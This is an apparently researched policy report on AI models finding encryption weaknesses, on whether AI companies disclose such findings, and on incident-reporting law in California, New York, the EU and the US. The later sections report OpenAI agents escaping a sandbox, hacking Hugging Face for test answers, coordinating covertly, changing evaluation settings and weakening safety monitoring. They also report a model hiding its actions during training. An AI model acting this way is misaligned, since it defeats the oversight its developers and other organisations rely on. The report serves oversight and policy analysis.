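These figures correct the study's first version, which counted some duplicate reports from Google's automated testing software. Fixing such errors lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each. Rediscovery tended to come early. Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones. Herr and colleagues explicitly reject RAND's rediscovery rate of under 1% within 90 days.

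OpenSSL looks like the best guide to encryption, but its rate of double discovery is based on two cases and incomplete records. The records don't even include the double discovery of Heartbleed, a famous OpenSSL flaw that went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish company found it within days of each other.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in who was searching. Herr and colleagues counted cases where any two parties reported the same flaw to its maker, and many of these people use similar tools on the same popular products. RAND compared one skilled private group with everyone who disclosed flaws publicly. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private groups look for different flaws and use different methods to find them. Public searchers often use fuzzing, feeding a program faulty input until it crashes, while a specialist reading the code by hand finds other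 flaws.

Neither study could count cases where an intelligence service found a flaw and kept quiet, although those are the rediscoveries a government most needs to know about. The true rediscovery rates are therefore probably higher than the measured ones. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar criticism of the RAND study, noting that how often flaws become public isn't quite the question that most concerns critics. (The VEP, or Vulnerabilities Equities Process, is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it secret.) The article adds that the dataset is small and may be unusual.

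AI probably raises them further. Ablon and Bogart observed that searchers who used the same techniques could find many of the same flaws, even deeply buried ones, and AI models make the same techniques available to many people at once. The attack on HAWK that its expert reviewers had missed mostly combined tools that specialists already knew, and the work was cheap enough for another company with a similar model to repeat. If Chinese models really are about 90 days behind, a weakness that an American model finds easily may be one that a Chinese model can find a few months later.

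Overlap may be lower when a program has thousands of undiscovered flaws, because two models could each find hundreds and have few in common. A discovery that needed enormous computing power or an unusually persistent researcher may also stay unique for longer. The 2017 rates are therefore most likely to be too low for weaknesses that models find with little computing power or effort.

### When looking pays: a worked example

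Suppose a widely used encryption method has a hidden weakness, and its users already plan to replace it in 36 months. Suppose also that a company would find the weakness if it searched now. It would then tell the people who can replace the method, and they would finish sooner. Each month there is some chance that an attacker finds the weakness independently. If the company has found it, there is also some chance each month that the attacker gets it through a leak or theft.

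We can compare the two options by the chance that an attacker has the weakness before the replacement is complete. If the company doesn't search, this chance is 1 − (1 − r)³⁶, where r is the monthly chance of rediscovery. If it does search, the chance is 1 − [(1 − r)(1 − k)]ᵀ, where k is the monthly chance of a leak and T is the number of months the faster replacement takes. All the inputs below are invented, although a rediscovery chance of 1% a month is close to Herr and colleagues' overall rate spread over a year.

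| Case | Rediscovery per month | Leak per month | Months to replace after a search | Attacker gets it if the company searches | Attacker gets it if nobody searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick replacement | 1% | 1% | 6 | 11% | 30% |
| Slow replacement | 1% | 1% | 30 | 45% | 30% |
| Quick replacement, obscure weakness | 0.1% | 1% | 6 | 6% | 4% |
| Quick replacement, capable rivals | 5% | 1% | 6 | 31% | 84% |
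| Slow replacement, capable rivals | 5% | 1% | 30 | 84% | 84% |

As a rule of thumb, searching is worthwhile when T/36 is smaller than r/(r + k). If rediscovery and a leak are equally likely, the search must cut the replacement time by more than half. Better security at the company lowers k and makes more searches worthwhile. The worst result comes when a company searches but tells nobody who can fix the problem, because this adds the risk of a leak and the replacement still takes 36 months.

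A company can't know how obscure a weakness is before finding it, but the effort the search takes gives a clue. If a model finds the weakness in an afternoon, rivals probably can too, whereas if the search takes months on the world's largest computers, perhaps nobody else would have found it. This favors searching systems already in use about as thoroughly as a capable rival could. There is little reason to limit the search for weaknesses in methods that nobody has adopted yet, since those methods are easy to reject.

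The example leaves out two reasons to search. An attacker who finds a weakness that no defender knows about may exploit it unnoticed for years, and under "harvest now, decrypt later" every extra month on the old encryption method adds to the messages that someone can eventually read. The example also leaves out a reason against searching, because it treats each search as affecting only one weakness. In practice, a search also teaches people and models how to attack other systems.

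### The bird-flu experiments

The closest precedent is from virology. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird-flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Such work became known as gain-of-function research, because it gives a virus a new or stronger ability.

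The arguments were much the same as those about AI and encryption. Supporters said that the same mutations might arise naturally, and that knowing them would help health officials watch for dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Critics feared an accident or a copycat, and doubted that surveillance was good enough to use the knowledge. In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

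In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause halted 21 projects, though officials later let ten of them go ahead. When the government lifted the pause in December 2017, new rules required a panel to review the riskiest proposals before they received money. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. Officials cleared Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams to resume work under these rules. In May 2025, an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote a new policy.

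Years of debate did not settle how large the risk was. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied with an estimate of less than once in 33 billion years. Anyone who puts real numbers into the worked example above should expect disagreements about the chance of a leak, though perhaps smaller ones.

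The encryption case is easier in some ways. A stolen attack on encryption does harm only when someone uses it, while an escaped virus can spread by itself and no one can recall it. Users of threatened encryption also have a replacement ready, whereas in 2011 nobody could have protected the world's population from a new pandemic flu within months. In other ways the encryption case is harder. A thief can copy a file without anyone noticing, while a virus sample has to physically leave a laboratory. Rivals with similar models may also repeat a discovery far sooner than nature would produce a particular set of mutations.

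The 2014 pause is a poor guide to enforcement because it worked through federal grants. It didn't bind researchers with other funding, and AI companies pay for their own research. The pause was also public, so scientists could read the terms, challenge them and apply for exemptions, whereas outsiders know of the NSA's reported request only through the press.

The rule about safer experiments transfers better. A company that wants to know whether its model can break encryption can often find out by testing it on an unadopted candidate like HAWK or a deliberately weakened cipher. It would need a further reason, such as evidence that rivals are close, to test the model on a system that people depend on.

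## Do AI companies keep important findings to themselves?

A company that finds a dangerous capability may keep quiet because disclosure would help attackers or because it would cost the company money, and outsiders can't easily tell which. There is good evidence that AI companies hold back some research for commercial reasons, but very little on how often they hold back findings that the public urgently needs.

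### Why silence can pay

A company's lead is most valuable while rivals don't know how to copy it. Delaney and Acharya give the example of Google, where by August 2025 AI was generating more than a quarter of new code and engineers were using an internal assistant trained on the company's own data. If a company reports what such a tool can do, competitors learn what to build. A full report also reveals methods, because the instructions and software that bring out an ability in one model may work on another.

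Opponents can also use a finding in court, because a written test result shows that the company knew of a danger. California is suing over the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems, and alleges that the attack was foreseeable. Any internal report predicting such behavior would help the state's case.

Companies also have investors and customers to consider. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Axios said they were trying to convince Wall Street of their growth and governments of their caution. An alarming finding makes that harder because it usually leads to safeguards, which get in customers' way. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic, whose customers had complained about refusals, said its new models would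 intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions.

Companies may have reasons to keep even safety research private. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with current and former staff, calls this "safety hoarding." A technique that makes models more reliable is a selling point, so a company may not want rivals to have it. If the technique is too expensive to use, publishing it may lead people to ask why the company doesn't use it. The essay presents these motives as speculation, and suggests that most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished because writing papers takes time and much of the work consists of small engineering improvements that nobody thinks are worth a paper.

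### Why economists expected sellers to talk

According to a well-known argument, this kind of silence shouldn't last. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but may not lie about them. If buyers can tell when he is holding something back, they will assume the worst, so he does best by revealing everything. The economist Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time.

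Suppose five companies each sell one AI model. The models are worth $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 a month to a buyer. Buyers know these five values but not which model has which value, and they pay whatever they expect a model to be worth. Each company knows its own model's value and can prove it for free.

If five companies with models worth $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 all stay silent about what their models are worth, buyers offer the average, $30. The companies with the $40 and $50 models can get more by proving their value, so they do. Buyers then know that a silent company's model is worth $10, $20 or $30, and they cut their offer to $20. That gives the $30 company a reason to speak. The offer falls to $15, so the $20 company speaks too. Buyers can then tell that the one company still silent has the $10 model. Economists call this process unraveling.

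Unraveling depends on demanding assumptions. If they held for AI safety, a company that published no test results would suffer as much as one that published terrible results, and a law requiring disclosure would be a needless expense. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight of these assumptions, including that disclosure is free, that sellers know their own quality, and that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. The paper's survey of markets from restaurants to hospitals found that voluntary disclosure is often incomplete.

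### Where the argument breaks down

The accounting scholar Ronald Dye offered one explanation for managers' silence in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In the resulting model, investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, and a manager with no news can't prove it.

The same thing can happen in the market for AI models. Imagine ten companies, five of which never tested their models. The other five did, and found the values in the example above. An untested model is worth $30 on average. If the companies with the $10 and $20 models keep quiet, buyers face seven silent companies whose models are worth an average of (5 × 30 + 10 + 20) / 7, or about $25.71. The $30 company still gains by speaking, but the two worst companies now get more than their models are worth, because buyers can't tell them apart from the companies that never tested. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial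 Markets Lecture 8* shows that the more likely it is that a manager is uninformed, the more bad news informed managers can hide.

A frontier developer is in a similar situation. When a company says nothing about whether its model can break a cipher, it may have found an attack, tried and failed, or never looked. The AES episode makes all three believable. Milgrom's proof assumes that buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," and he left the case where they can't for others to explore.

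Robert Verrecchia argued in 1983 that companies withhold information because disclosing it can harm them. Zhu, in *Verrecchia (1983)*, describes this as the harm to a company when competitors or others use what it reveals. Without this harm, every company would disclose, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted.

In this version of the example, the original five companies have all tested, and proving a model's value helps rivals enough to cost the company $12. The $50 company speaks, because it keeps $38 instead of the $30 it would get by staying silent. The offer to silent companies then drops to $25, so the $40 company speaks and keeps $28. The offer drops again, to $20. The $30 company would keep only $18 if it spoke, so it stays silent, as do the two companies below it.

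A more open outcome is also possible with the same numbers. If buyers expected the $30 company to speak, they would offer silent companies only $15, so the $30 company would speak and get $18. But three companies are worse off in this outcome and none is better off. Smith proves that whenever the model allows two outcomes, companies prefer the quieter one. An industry that reports little therefore has little reason to change, even if each company would report more once buyers expected it.

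How much a disclosure helps rivals depends on what it reveals. A company that shows it has an advantage nobody can copy may discourage competitors, but capability findings more often help them work out where to look.

Buyers are also less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which people with private information revealed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the people they withheld it from were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who buy AI models quickly learn whether a model is slow or expensive, but they get almost no feedback about rare disasters.

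Unraveling can at best discipline companies that hide faults in what they sell, because it relies on buyers paying less when they suspect such faults. It does not push companies to disclose findings about the outside world. If a developer's model discovers a weakness in internet encryption, the developer has learned nothing bad about its own product, and most of the people at risk are not its customers. Buyers therefore have no reason to pay less if it keeps quiet.

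### What people inside the companies have described

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a process in which researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. One researcher said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. It is the design behind nearly all current language models, and competitors built their businesses on it.

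Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays the claim that DeepMind held back research showing weaker performance by Google's own models, and research exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. The embargo on strategic papers is ordinary commercial behavior, and most companies have never published their best ideas. Withholding unfavorable comparisons is more troubling, because the disclosure models predict it and it gives customers a false picture. Still, these accounts come from unnamed staff, and none describes DeepMind concealing an imminent danger.

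In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

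According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, OpenAI disagreed, saying it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. The article also reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company that makes the technology it studies, but an executive could also use it to reject almost any paper that describes a problem without solving it.

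*On closed-door AI safety research* includes conflicting accounts from current and former staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. A former OpenAI policy researcher complained that papers were much harder to publish if they raised a problem without offering a solution. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to extreme risks, but that colleagues might face more pressure than Gao did. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, recalled pushback on several projects. Calvin French-Owen, who had also left, wrote that OpenAI does more safety work than outsiders suppose but doesn't publish most of it. Two Anthropic researchers described their colleagues as largely free to publish, subject to the effort involved and the risk of misuse. These people worked on different teams at different times, so they may all be right.

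### The Medicare breach and the three dismissals

Two disputes in 2026 were about what OpenAI told people outside the company. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable," though its direct effects were minor.

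How badly the delay reflects on OpenAI depends on when its staff found out. If they knew in June, they waited about three months to tell a government that an AI agent had got into one of its systems. If they discovered the breach later, while reviewing old records, the main failure was in monitoring the agent. Either way, the breach's small effects only partly excuse the delay, because the portal's owner was better placed than OpenAI to judge what the agent had touched and couldn't start checking until it knew about the breach.

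On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

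Both accounts could be partly true. An evaluator needs detailed information about how a model behaves and how the company monitors it, and some of that information is sensitive for good reasons. A researcher could therefore break a legitimate rule by sharing what an evaluator needs. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced its rules fairly or used them to punish people for being candid.

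In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Whoever is right about the dismissals, and whatever the company intended, employees will say less if they believe that talking to an evaluator could end their careers. This matters more at an AI company than at most others because so few outsiders can see an unreleased model for themselves.

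### Promises, reports and scores

It is easier to check whether companies have kept their public promises. In 2023 leading AI companies voluntarily promised the White House, among other things, to publish reports for all new significant public releases. In the spring of 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing safety results. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that the model card, a document like Anthropic's system cards, was "forthcoming," but it had not appeared a week later. Fortune also reported that OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late, and that critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 short and lacking in detail.

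OpenAI then released GPT-4.1 with no system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. Some people argue that Google kept its promise, because the commitment didn't require a report on the same day as the model. Transformer replies that for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested Gemini for dangerous abilities. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its safety pledges.

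Reporting late on a public model is less serious than hiding a private one, since users can test the public model themselves. But as worded, the commitment applies only to public releases, so a company could have used a far more dangerous model internally for a year without having to report it to anyone.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, graded 16 companies on the 2023 commitments. The average company earned about half the available points, though OpenAI earned 83%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), where 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues could grade only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had published nothing about it. The study is therefore a better measure of openness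 than of conduct.

Academic researchers run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about how they build, test and distribute their models. These are some results from its December 2025 edition.

| Company | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Average of all 13 companies | 41 |

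The index's average score had been 58 in 2024. Part of the fall reflects changes in the criteria and in which companies were included, so it doesn't mean that the same companies became a third less open. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose much more than its competitors and stay in business, though IBM isn't racing to build the most capable model and has less to lose. The index is only loosely related to private capability findings. Many of its questions concern training data, computing power and how people use a model, and a company could answer all of these while concealing a discovery about encryption.

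### How far ahead are the unreleased models?

The longer companies use models in private, the more there is to conceal. Outsiders can't directly measure how long models stay private, but a few cases give an idea. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. In the summer of 2025, it had a model that could earn a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Delaney and Acharya wrote that the public would not get it for months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it.

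Delaney and Acharya cite METR's finding that the length of software task a leading model could complete about half the time was doubling roughly every seven months. At that pace, a model seven months ahead of public models could handle tasks roughly twice as long, and one six weeks ahead could handle tasks about 15% longer. If abilities double faster, the same delay means a larger gap in ability. The calculation assumes smooth progress, but when a skill arrives suddenly, as Mythos Preview's ability to attack Firefox did, a gap of weeks can matter a great deal.

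A gap between training a model and releasing it isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because much of that time goes to the safety testing that critics want companies to do. A company that released every model the day it finished training would have no secrets, but it would also have no safeguards. OpenAI also announced the mathematics result before releasing the model, so the public knew roughly what the private model could do, at least in mathematics, where the news reflected well on the company.

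### Evidence that companies are fairly open

Companies do publish a good deal that makes them look bad. Anthropic releases a system card with each new model family, and "risk reports" every three to six months that outside parties review. This is the company's own description of its practices, but the documents are public. The Mythos Preview card, for example, discloses that the model tried to hide its actions during training, which a company bent on concealment would have left out.

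OpenAI has also reported on its own agents. By mid-October 2026, according to Fortune, it had published 19 cases of misbehavior, most of them from May or June. A few days later it described two more, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The dates suggest that some reports came months after the events. Even so, a company that publishes 21 such cases is hard to call simply secretive.

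OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models in 2025, and each published weaknesses it found in the other's products. Publishing a rival's weaknesses may not have been much of a sacrifice. But Anthropic also reported that OpenAI's o3 model was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The disclosure models don't predict that a seller will volunteer such a comparison. A reputation for honesty may matter more to a company than avoiding one unflattering result, especially if it markets itself on safety.

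In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls the agreement welcome but says it is unclear how binding it is. Competitors can use information shared this way to protect their models without the public learning of it.

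Companies also have a commercial reason to disclose dangerous capabilities. A model that is too dangerous to release sounds like a very good model, and investors may hear a warning as an advertisement. OpenAI announced Astra's "critical" cybersecurity level while it was preparing to sell shares. The company may well have been sincere, but it was also telling every potential customer that Astra was powerful. For findings like this, the problem may be exaggeration, particularly when the company reveals only that an ability exists and outsiders can't check it.

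These motives suggest that companies are most likely to keep quiet about failed safeguards, unfavorable comparisons and methods that rivals could copy. Companies gain much more from announcing an impressive ability, even a frightening one. The DeepMind reports and the dispute over OpenAI's economists fit this pattern, while the Mythos Preview card and OpenAI's incident reports go against it. Openness about one subject is therefore weak evidence of openness about another.

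### Secrets that nobody has found

Outsiders know about some concealed findings only because someone leaked, resigned, sued or eventually published, and they can't count the secrets that companies kept successfully. Suppose outsiders have learned of five important findings that companies withheld. The total would be about ten if half of such secrets come out, but about 100 if only one in 20 does. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

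The known cases are not a representative sample. OpenAI and Google appear often partly because reporters follow them closely and they have many former employees. A smaller company, or one whose staff never talk to the press, might conceal more yet appear in fewer known cases. Employees are also more likely to leak grievances they recognize, such as a blocked paper. A dangerous result known to six people under strict instructions to keep it secret is much less likely to reach a newspaper.

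The encryption weaknesses show how little an outsider might notice. During the weeks or months before the official warning of December 2, the public had no reliable sign that the weaknesses existed. The warning came only because the companies had told the government. Hashes like those Anthropic published in April are a partial remedy, since they cover only the findings a company chooses to record.

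## What must a company report under the law as it stands?

None of the main AI laws clearly required Anthropic or OpenAI to tell anyone about the weaknesses they found in encryption. Existing rules mostly require a company to report harm that has already happened or to describe a model when it goes on sale, and the encryption findings involved neither. The most relevant rules are a California law, a New York law that takes effect in January 2027, the EU's AI Act, and a voluntary framework that the US government set up in 2026.

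### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The model doesn't have to be on sale. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four situations:

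- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

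If the incident puts lives at immediate risk, the company has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a company's model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or help cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

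One duty in SB 53 applies to unreleased models even when no incident has occurred. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large frontier developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The public can't request these summaries, and only officials with a specific need may read them. SB 53 expressly lets officials forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it has no such provision for the summaries. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object to limits of this kind. They argue that the summaries are likely to contain information about national security, which states often lack the expertise to handle.

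Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and only large developers face fines, which can reach $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the state can fine.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's law. The amended text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definitions almost word for word but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Companies need that office's approval to depart from the three-month schedule. The office may also share the summaries with other government bodies and write additional reporting rules. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according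 to the law firm Davis Polk.

Illinois followed in July with a law that also takes effect in January 2027. The law will require third-party audits from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

### The European Union

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk." It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm Hannes Snellman, says that providers must notify the European Commission of such a model. Officials learn from the notice that a very large model exists, but not what anyone has discovered with it.

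Providers must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This is a lower threshold than California's, since serious property damage can qualify even when it is well below $1 billion.

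The EU Artificial Intelligence Act is less clear about whether companies must report on unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so on a plain reading a company has no duty to report what such a model does. But one of the Act's introductory recitals calls for a report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident, and development comes before release. Courts can use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but not to override them.

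A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Companies can rely on such codes to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't must show this another way, according to the provision quoted in Prighter's *General-purpose AI models*. The Code sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. It also requires a report on each model, covering the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies what a company must disclose about its internal deployments.

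The Commission must keep the information it receives confidential. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The US voluntary framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." A company can ask for this decision while it is still developing a model, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

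The order creates no penalty for staying out and states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement. Officials reportedly completed the framework in early August but have not published it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements that let NIST examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release but did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

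| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act | US: voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of models with systemic risk | Companies that choose to take part |
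| What triggers a report | A critical safety incident; for large developers, also any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same | A serious incident | A planned release |
| Do unreleased models count? | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes, if the company offers access |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Federal government |
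| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | Without undue delay | None |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Same | Confidential | Confidential |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### Did anyone have to report the encryption findings?

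Anthropic and OpenAI say they told the US government promptly. If they had stayed silent, they probably would not have broken any of these rules.

Under SB 53, discovering the weaknesses was not a critical safety incident, because nobody had been hurt and no model is known to have deceived its developer. The summaries of risk from internal use are more relevant, since unreleased models made the discoveries. But they cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines to include cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight. The obvious danger is instead that a criminal or a foreign government will use the attack, with people directing it. A cautious company might report the finding anyway, because an unsupervised model could use the attack too, but the law does not clearly require this.

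SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that says nothing is unlikely to break that rule.

The other rules are no stricter. The RAISE Act was not yet in force. In the EU, a discovery that has harmed nobody is not a serious incident, even if the rules cover unreleased models. The US framework gives officials a chance to test a model before release but does not require a company to hand over what the model has already found. Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies can find software flaws and distribute fixes, but taking part is voluntary, and the encryption weaknesses are not software flaws.

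### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attackers were its own agents. Arnold and Llerena recount that the company had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and placed the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape, then hacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

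Arnold and Llerena conclude that the state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so the only reporting category that could apply is the one for models that deceive their developers. The agents had clearly got around OpenAI's restrictions, but in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it. The exception for deliberate tests probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The incident must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk. That is the hardest condition to meet, because the breach fell far short of killing dozens of people or causing $1 billion in damage.

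Later evidence strengthens the case for a duty to report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to want mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI said that on July 19 five agents ran commands on its own research computers and changed evaluation settings. Changing those settings looks much more like subverting a developer's controls than breaking into another company does. Hundreds of agents joining an attack that nobody ordered is also better evidence of catastrophic risk than one agent cheating. Still, a court would have to decide whether the agents' conduct was deceptive and whether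 the added risk was large enough.

Outsiders can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, since the public can't request one and California's first anonymized summary of incidents isn't due until 2027. A report could also have met the legal requirements with little detail. Arnold and Llerena want to know how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach and how quickly it warned Hugging Face, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to report any of this.

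In Europe the breach has become an early test of the AI Act. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes the original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The AI Office sent formal questions to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient.

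*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The exclusion for research before release helps OpenAI more with its unreleased model than with GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had started offering GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June. The Commission would also have to show that the breach caused a kind of harm listed in the definition of a serious incident. Serious harm to property seems the closest fit.

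As of December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could begin that month. The AI Office was able to demand answers before anyone had settled whether OpenAI had a duty to report. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no similar power.

### Reporting incidents and reporting capabilities

California's legislators wanted companies to report both incidents that have happened and what their AI models could do. In the findings at the start of SB 53, they wrote that incident reporting would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge." But a company that discovers during testing that its model can break into web browsers has no incident to report if nobody is harmed.

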